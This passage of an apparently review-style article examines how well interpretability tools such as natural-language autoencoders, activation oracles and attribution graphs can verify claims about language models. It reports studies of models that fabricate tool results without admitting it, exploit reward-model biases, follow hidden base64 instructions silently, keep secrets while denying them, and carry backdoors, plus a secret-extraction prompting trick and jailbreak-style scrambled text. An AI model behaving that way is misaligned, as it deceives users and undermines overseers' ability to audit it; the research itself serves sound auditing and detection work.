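
All of the error rates so far concern claims that someone can check against a text. Safety researchers care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test" or "the model plans to mislead the user", which the text may neither confirm nor contradict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results do not cover such claims, and Denamganaï points out that an NLA could be better or worse at them. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the others. That is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured whether the error rate for the other claims is at least that high.

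The accuracy reward does not close this gap, because Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". The reward therefore does not directly train the verbaliser to get these claims right, and readers might wrongly trust them more once the checkable details around them are reliable.

Researchers can sometimes test such claims indirectly, by changing something that ought to change the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness. Their NLA's explanations mentioned it more often on test transcripts than on ordinary conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. Mentions also rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept these results as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between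 tests and ordinary conversations. But they object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where they could check a description against the model's behaviour. In one test, they gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. They then checked whether the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the result as invented, for example by mentioning "mock license records". Such signs appeared in only about 1% of descriptions of transcripts without fabrication. The NLA detected more fabrications when the researchers averaged activations over several tokens, until the window became longer than the invented passage. But an invented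 licence number may also look invented, so the verbaliser could have inferred the fabrication itself.

Their other test was whether the NLA's descriptions could show why Qwen had given a wrong answer. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen chose that wrong option, they counted it as misled by the square if it answered correctly without the square, and as not misled if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge then tried to tell these cases apart from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. The judge's scores improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither further training nor any of the changes to the NLA raised them much higher. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without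 the square.

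## How far can circuit explanations be verified?

Transcoders and NLAs are both trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which doesn't guarantee a correct account of what the target model computes. Supporters of circuit analysis answer that they test their explanations by intervening on the model. The strength of these tests depends on how closely the attribution graph matches the model, whether its labels are right, and how many other explanations would have passed them.

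### How closely the graph follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors can compound from layer to layer, and the replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

On a single prompt, error terms make up the difference, and tracing stops at each of them. In one example graph from the research model, 61% of the influence on the output ran along unbroken paths from the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error terms. On unusual text, error terms can hide almost all of the computation. When a user asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.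 This is a serious gap for safety work, because jailbreaks often use unusual text.

The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt", but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model repeated it. When Claude correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter next to that option but didn't show how the model identified the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

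Inactive features can matter too. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude invents an answer requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a standard graph includes only active features.

Even where the graph is complete, the replacement model may work differently from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Results were better in another test, where the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

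Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter of prompts, though they say it is hard to quantify precisely. They add that even their successful examples capture only a small part of what the model does. For example, they found features for a rhyme word Claude had planned in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Because the method can miss parts of what a model does, they think that failing to find a problem with it would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

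### Labels are explanations too

A feature's label is itself a short natural-language explanation. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways researchers score labels. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. In detection, the language model uses the label to judge which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

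All three methods test only whether the label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One of them lowers the probability of "Austin" in places where "Austin" is the likely next word. Someone who looked only at where it is active might label it "say Austin", which would score well even though the feature has the opposite effect.

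A label can also fit the usual examples but be wrong about when the feature is active. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to represent sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed its activations in the examples. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts activity on 27 + 48. The researchers found the mistake because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusal, where nobody can list every case.

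Some labels are too broad. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so each "say during" feature must represent something narrower than its label.

Circuit researchers reply that, besides example texts, they look at which words a feature promotes and which other features it connects to. They have found that even imperfect labels reveal a good deal of structure. But a reader who sees only the finished diagram has to trust the labels.

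### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a faithful graph with accurate labels could be one of several that fit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, given the model's assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of circuits allow only one explanation, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

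The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid assignments per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

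They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they set those neurons to the values they would have on a different input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. This is the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

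Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations, although they may explain the computation in much the same way. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added random noise, so testing circuits on it rules out few candidates. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A language model performs far more tasks but is also far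 larger, and the experiments don't show which difference would affect the number of explanations more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

On a pragmatic view, several circuit explanations of a behaviour are acceptable if each one predicts and controls it. This is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions. But a safety researcher may want to use a circuit to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs or after an edit to its weights, and circuits that agreed on every earlier test could disagree in those cases.

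### Plausible findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

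Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. They then had a Llama model write and score labels for the SAE features. In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control where a token's input vector changed every time it appeared.

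The labels for the random networks may have been correct, because a random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can find features for particular words in it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, but in the later layers of the trained models they responded to a wider range. The SAEs had therefore found different features in the trained models, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. The scores separated trained from random networks better when the models were small.

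In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on real activations but fixed either the feature directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values. In a third version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when single features had to identify concepts. However, the third version could still learn a good deal, because a direction could keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it.

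They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them, much as an NLA can reconstruct activations from false descriptions. Missing the rare features is the most serious problem, because a safety researcher may be looking for something the model seldom represents.

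*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on randomised networks too. If *B* is the number of random networks, the result has the p-value

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A result that beats those from all 100 random networks has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to linear probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing on every layer of BERT, an older language model, but did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT on any layer. Probes for the location of places passed the test in the final layers of a small Pythia model. Such controls take little effort and show how much of a finding comes from the input or the method itself.

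### What a successful intervention shows

This objection applies much less to the Dallas experiment. A random network wouldn't answer "Austin", and we would have no reason to expect it to answer "Sacramento" after swapping in its features from the Oakland prompt. Interventions also act on the original model, so their results can show that an explanation is wrong.

One such prediction failed when Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. Their graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have led it to add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiments supported the separate paths but refuted the explanation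 that Claude replaces the suppressed digit with a copy of the other one.

Most of their tests were less precise. They usually altered a whole group of features and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This confirms that the group can influence the answer, but it tests only a few of a graph's predictions. Ideally, they write, a researcher could predict how changing any feature at any layer affects every other feature.

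A successful intervention also doesn't show that the features are the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAE features could be used to change one fact about something without changing others. Partly random SAEs scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

When a model has backup routes, an intervention that has no effect doesn't show that the targeted component is unused. Backup routes may explain why GPT-2 performed so well without the fifteen name features that Munigety removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either neuron leaves the output unchanged, so each on its own passes as a complete circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

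We can tell the circuits apart with a different intervention. If we set A to 0 while X is 1, the circuit containing only A predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1 through B. Setting B to 0 refutes the circuit containing only B in the same way. The circuit with both neurons predicts every result correctly. So interventions can rule out rival explanations, provided researchers choose interventions for which the explanations predict different results. In a large model with backup routes that operate only in some contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will do this.

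### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers seldom know a language model's true circuit, so benchmarks mostly test whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits on four kinds of task, including arithmetic and sentences about Mary and John like Munigety's. They define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

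f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here *m* measures how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points higher than the alternative, the disabled model 0 points higher and the circuit 3 points higher, then f = 0.75.

They calculate *f* for circuits of different sizes, starting from 0.1% of the model's connections, and average its distance from 1. A perfect method would score 0, and choosing connections at random scores about 0.7. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition on the same benchmark. The best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on arithmetic and the sentences about names, and 0.18 on the hardest science questions.

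Even a score near zero doesn't show that a small, readable circuit accounts for the behaviour. The score is an average that gives equal weight to every circuit size, so nine-tenths of the weight falls on circuits with more than a tenth of the model's connections.

The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit for the task with names. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance, and its score is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. In Arad and colleagues' results, a random ranking scored 0.44 and five methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81, which means these methods found much of the circuit but made many mistakes.

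The two measures can also rank methods differently. The method that scored 0.71 on the known circuit came within 0.03 of perfect faithfulness on the same task in GPT-2. Another method scored 0.78 on the known circuit but was 0.29 away from perfect faithfulness in GPT-2. Good imitation is therefore an unreliable sign that a method has found the right circuit. However, this comparison uses only one known circuit, and circuits that researchers train into a model may differ from those that develop in ordinary training.

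Some of the competition's gains came from averaging the rankings of several methods. Others came from discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. The circuit a researcher finds can therefore depend on which examples they used.

Another part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model represents a concept. A method passes if swapping the part of the activation it identifies changes the answer as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than the raw numbers in the activation. The best method, distributed alignment search, uses examples of the desired effect to learn which part to swap.

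In the later competition, methods that read the activations in more flexible, nonlinear ways did even better. But flexibility can also make a false explanation fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025), who found that tests of this kind can support explanations of random networks. Repeating the competition on randomised models would show how much of the improvement comes from that flexibility.

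### Different kinds of error

Activation explainers often add false details, such as an invented name or motive, whereas circuit analysis more often leaves things out. The graph for "Aunt Sally" correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the prediction, but it omits how the model found that earlier "Sally". When circuit analysis does add something false, the mistake is usually in a label or in a step that occurs in the replacement model but not in the original model.

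Repeating the analysis is a more useful check on verbalisers than on circuits. A verbaliser's invented details often change from one description to the next, whereas recomputing an attribution graph gives the same numbers each time, including any that reflect a shortcut in the transcoder. To find such mistakes, researchers need to change the transcoder, the examples or the intervention.

If a natural-language explanation invents a motive, an auditor could go looking for a plan the model never had. A developer working from an incomplete circuit could disable the one route they found and wrongly believe they had removed the behaviour, while the model still produced it by another route.

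## What a state contains versus how it was computed

Even if every NLA description were true and every attribution graph matched the target model, the two would explain different things. A description covers what one state contains, while a graph shows how earlier states produced later ones. Researchers have used both to study how Claude plans a rhyme, which makes the difference easier to see.

### Planning a rhyme

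Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, rather than choosing it only at the end. At the line break, features for the rhyming sound activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.

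Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone led Claude to reword the middle of the line to suit "habit". The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

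Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the same plan at the same line break in Opus 4.6, and editing the description changed the rhyme about half the time. The description identifies the text as playful verse building up to a punchline, and it suggests several ways the next line could lead to "rabbit". A graph traced back from "rabbit" could leave out some of this, such as the poem's tone, because it keeps only the features that contributed most to that word. But the description doesn't show which earlier words led to the plan, or how the plan affected the words in between. It also quotes lines of verse that the text doesn't contain.

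After the edit, Opus 4.6 wrote some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit hadn't given the model a fully coherent new plan. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer or be spread over several tokens. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". For Haiku, the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan, so that earlier circuit analysis may have helped by showing where to intervene.

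### Information that the model doesn't use

Finding "rabbit" in an activation at the line break isn't enough to show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may likewise already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next even if it didn't.

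They applied this definition to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. In its attribution graphs, features for the planned word "accountant" promoted features for the article "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying its planning features by five often corrected the choice. Both effects were much weaker when the researchers stopped the planning features from acting through other features. So "accountant" influenced the article largely through intermediate steps. A description that named only the planned word would have missed them.

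Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Near the end of the second line, the larger models attended back to the end of the first and copied the rhyming sound forward. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with features for another, the largest models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the line's new wording did not make that rhyme easier to reach, so the models were planning forward with little sign of planning backward. An accurate description of the activations at the end of the first line might mention the coming rhyme in both Qwen3 and Claude, even though only Claude appears to build the second line around it.

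In an even smaller model, information at the line break had no detectable effect on the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. The activations at the following line break differed too, so they contained information about that word. Jacopin then replaced the line-break activation at every layer with the one from the other poem and let the model write the fourth line. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines.

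Steering with transcoder features at the line break changed the text but not the rhyme. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word became the first word of the new line 703 times. Because the models were far smaller than Claude, Jacopin treats the results as a limit on how far the Claude finding generalises, not as a refutation. An explainer could correctly report the last word of the third line from this activation, and a reader who knew about Claude's planning could mistake that word for a plan.

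### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An accurate list of what a state contains can still leave out how the model computed it, as addition shows. In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

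When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and Claude probably learned to describe it from human explanations. Claude learned separately how to do the sum, through training that rewarded correct predictions, so nothing required its description to match the method it used.

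That reply was ordinary output, but an activation explainer could give the same account, because it also starts from a language model that has read many descriptions of carrying. Even a truthful NLA description might give the sum as near 92 and ending in 5 without showing that Claude computed these facts separately. It could also give only the answer, 95, if that were enough to reconstruct the activation.

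Tracing the circuit also showed that Claude uses the same features for other purposes. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in some academic citations, where Claude has to work out the year from a journal's volume number. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, Claude predicted 1998. A description of the activation might mention a year ending in 5, but it wouldn't show that Claude had used the same feature as for 36 + 59.

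### Maths without written working

Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLA descriptions reveal the steps a model takes when it answers a maths problem immediately. They used about 900 school competition problems and the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each problem, they read the activation at the last token before the answer. Judge models checked whether the description mentioned the answer, a method, intermediate values or a coherent line of reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing modelled their maths test on this one.

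In the best cases, which were uncommon, the descriptions looked like the written steps of a solution. For the slope of a line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's NLA gave the correct formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant numbers. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. In 76% of those cases the description contained at least a hint of relevant working, but in only 16% did it resemble a chain of reasoning. Of the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, only one had a description that resembled a chain of reasoning. Llama's results were similar, and Qwen's NLA did much worse.

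Some of the working that a verbaliser describes could be guesswork. If it can recover the problem and guess the answer, it can make up steps that connect them, and this is easier when the answer is correct. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements, without activations. The best of ten imitations could reconstruct an activation as well as the real description, though a single imitation usually did worse. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the steps came from the model.

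When an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B received activations from the text of a problem, it could write a convincing solution that reached the right answer. It seemed to do this just as often when Qwen3-8B itself had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases the oracle was probably solving the problem rather than reporting how Qwen3-8B had tried to solve it.

The researchers also looked for descriptions that explained mistakes. One problem asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited this out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 problems, steering with an edit to the problem's own description corrected 11 answers, while steering with the edit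 from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation may have been enough to make Gemma try a different answer.

These NLAs may also have been too inaccurate for the task. When Hu and Greenblatt changed only the price in a problem about cans of soup, always guessing the average activation gave a smaller error than any of the three NLAs. There may also have been little reasoning for the NLAs to find. Preliminary probes could not predict the first token of Gemma's answer from the layer the NLA read, though they often could from the last layer. The test is therefore better evidence about the released NLAs than about what a more accurate one could reveal.

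### One layer and one position

An NLA description depends heavily on which layer the activation comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the general idea of reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the general idea.

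The descriptions also depend on the token position. In Bazzani and Mossing's study of models hiding a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's reply than anywhere else. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion. A sample of positions can therefore miss something the model writes openly.

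Researchers could learn more about what the model represents by reading many layers and positions, or by using an NLA that takes several layers at once, but they still wouldn't see how those representations are connected. Gemma's NLA gave the formula for the number of diagonals in an octagon at layer 38 and the answer, 20, at layer 39. Gemma may have recalled the formula and then applied it or, as Hu and Greenblatt point out, it may have memorised the answer and recalled the formula separately. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change the representation of the formula and see whether the answer changed.

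Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the geometry of representations among the things that NLAs can't currently reveal. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle. An accurate description of each day's activation would not reveal the circle, because it would not give the distances between that activation and the others.

Circuit analysis aims to provide the connections, but its standard graphs leave out what determines where the model attends. To try to fill this gap, Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, measured all 208 attention heads in Gemma 2 2B while steering its rhymes. The three heads whose attention changed the most are good candidates for carrying the choice of rhyme, but the change alone doesn't show that they do. Hanna and Ameisen went further for Qwen3, using interventions to confirm that features near the end of a line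 make the model attend back to the earlier rhyme.

### Information that words or features may miss

A language model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. A model may respond to the trigger without being able to say what it is, so an NLA might describe the behaviour but not its cause. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it hasn't appeared to limit their audits, but an audit that relied on NLAs would be unlikely to reveal anything the NLAs had failed to express.

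Circuit researchers can study a feature without naming it, by measuring which inputs activate it and removing it to see what changes. This helps only if the trigger has its own feature, or at least affects features the researchers can find.

SAEs and linear probes have a different blind spot, because they may miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a concept is present when they have the same sign. It is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe gives each point (x, y) the score

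s = w₁x + w₂y + c

The scores of the two points where the concept is present, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two points where it is absent, so no choice of weights can give both of the first pair higher scores than both of the second. An SAE could use a separate feature for each point where the concept is present, but no single feature would represent the concept. A language model could in principle recognise both cases and give them the same name.

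So far, however, there is little evidence that verbalisers benefit from this flexibility. Denamganaï reports that linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's verbaliser did. The failure of a few linear methods also doesn't show that information is nonlinear. Jacopin tried six standard methods for redirecting Gemma's rhymes, and all failed. Adding a transcoder feature at the end of the prompt worked, but this also adds a fixed direction to the activation, so the other methods may just have used the wrong directions.

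A dictionary can also lack a concept because it was rare or absent in the SAE's training data. For the model that exploited reward-model biases, an SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for one individual bias, chocolate in recipes, but investigators using it found none for reward-model bias in general. An NLA trained on similarly ordinary text did name the general idea. This difference isn't due only to the tools' vocabularies, because the NLA began as a copy of the model under study and had therefore learned about these biases before its own training started.

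### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that future explainers could do more than describe a state's contents. A general "activation language model" might identify which earlier tokens shaped a state, or predict how steering would change the output or what a patching experiment would show. This is somewhat plausible, since researchers have already trained models to predict some patching outcomes, and an explainer that starts with the target's weights may have learned to carry out similar computations.

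One activation often doesn't contain enough information for such a prediction, because the result also depends on other positions and on what later layers do. Two models could have the same activation at one position even though only one of them has a second route to its answer, and a patch would then change the answer only in the model without the second route. Bazzani and Mossing cite work in which NLAs and other activation-based methods gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting the effects of prompt edits.

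An explainer could predict the effects of interventions correctly without identifying the mechanism behind them. It might learn to predict "Sacramento" when Texas is replaced with California because that is the sensible answer, without representing the model's intermediate steps. A researcher could assemble a circuit from its predictions about many interventions, but the errors would accumulate. If each prediction had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten predictions would all be right only about 60% of the time.

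The proposal makes more sense as a way to choose experiments. If ten of 10,000 possible interventions have an important effect, an explainer that correctly classifies 95% of the important ones and 95% of the rest would flag nine or ten important interventions and about 500 others. Running only those would take about a twentieth of the work, and the results would expose the false alarms. But an explainer that learned from ordinary behaviour would be most likely to miss an unusual mechanism such as a backdoor, and nobody would run the experiment that could have revealed it.

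## Which approach finds more in audits and predicts behaviour better?

Model organisms let researchers measure how often a tool misses an unusual behaviour. They plant the behaviour in a model, give an investigator one tool at a time, and count how often the investigator finds it. This is a small version of an audit, which is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. The count means little without a comparison to black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, because a model's text often reveals much of the behaviour. White-box methods also read or change the model's activations. Bauer and colleagues advise researchers to test oracles on tasks that should be hard for a black-box monitor, and to check that these tasks are in fact hard for one.

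### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model built by Cywiński and colleagues (2025). In the first, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. In the second, models answer as though they know the user's gender but deny knowing it. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B receives extra instructions in base64, an encoding that most people can't read, and follows them without mentioning them.

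The oracle received activations from prompts designed to extract the secret, along with one direct question. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It identified the hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps that researchers tuned by hand for each task. The oracle needed only a question, though Karvonen and colleagues wrote two for each task and kept the one that did better on separate prompts.

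Black-box methods were stronger competitors. The best one had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting with words like "The secret is". A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompts worked well for detecting made-up facts, so reading activations may not be worth the effort for some everyday problems.

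### What fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both the original model and a fine-tuned version can run them on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Subtracting one activation from the other removes what they share and leaves the effect of the fine-tuning. On such differences, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle matched an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which combines steering with Patchscopes. On six models that had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, both scored about 2 out of 5, and black-box methods scored slightly less. A score of 2 means that the investigator identified the subject of the bad advice but did not notice that anything was wrong with the model. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

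Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried the same with the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. These NLAs had been trained only on whole activations, so the researchers first checked whether they could describe the result of adding and subtracting activations, using analogies such as king − man + woman, where the answer should be "queen". At the best token position, the descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time.

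They then described the differences for 20 Taboo versions of each model. For most versions, at least one description named the secret word. The signal was strongest in the fixed text that comes before the user's message, so an auditor may not need a clever prompt or any output from the model. But the words "book" and "song" appeared in the descriptions of nearly every version, so a mention is good evidence only if the word is rare in descriptions of other models.

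On three models that gave bad advice, a judge graded investigators' reports from 1 to 5:

| Subject of the bad advice | ADL | Oracle | NLA | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The oracle's lead over the NLA comes entirely from the finance model. On the other two models, the NLA averages 2.5 and the oracle 2.4. The black-box investigator is a weak baseline because it could send each model only five prompts. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the NLA's low scores partly to the form of its descriptions, which usually open by naming a genre, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing. As a result, the investigator mistook the genre for the main finding.

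Further training that rewarded the NLA for naming the secret words of six Taboo models helped it name those of seven others, but it helped much more with Qwen2.5-7B than with Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Unlike ordinary NLA training, this method requires known answers.

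### The model that exploited its reward model

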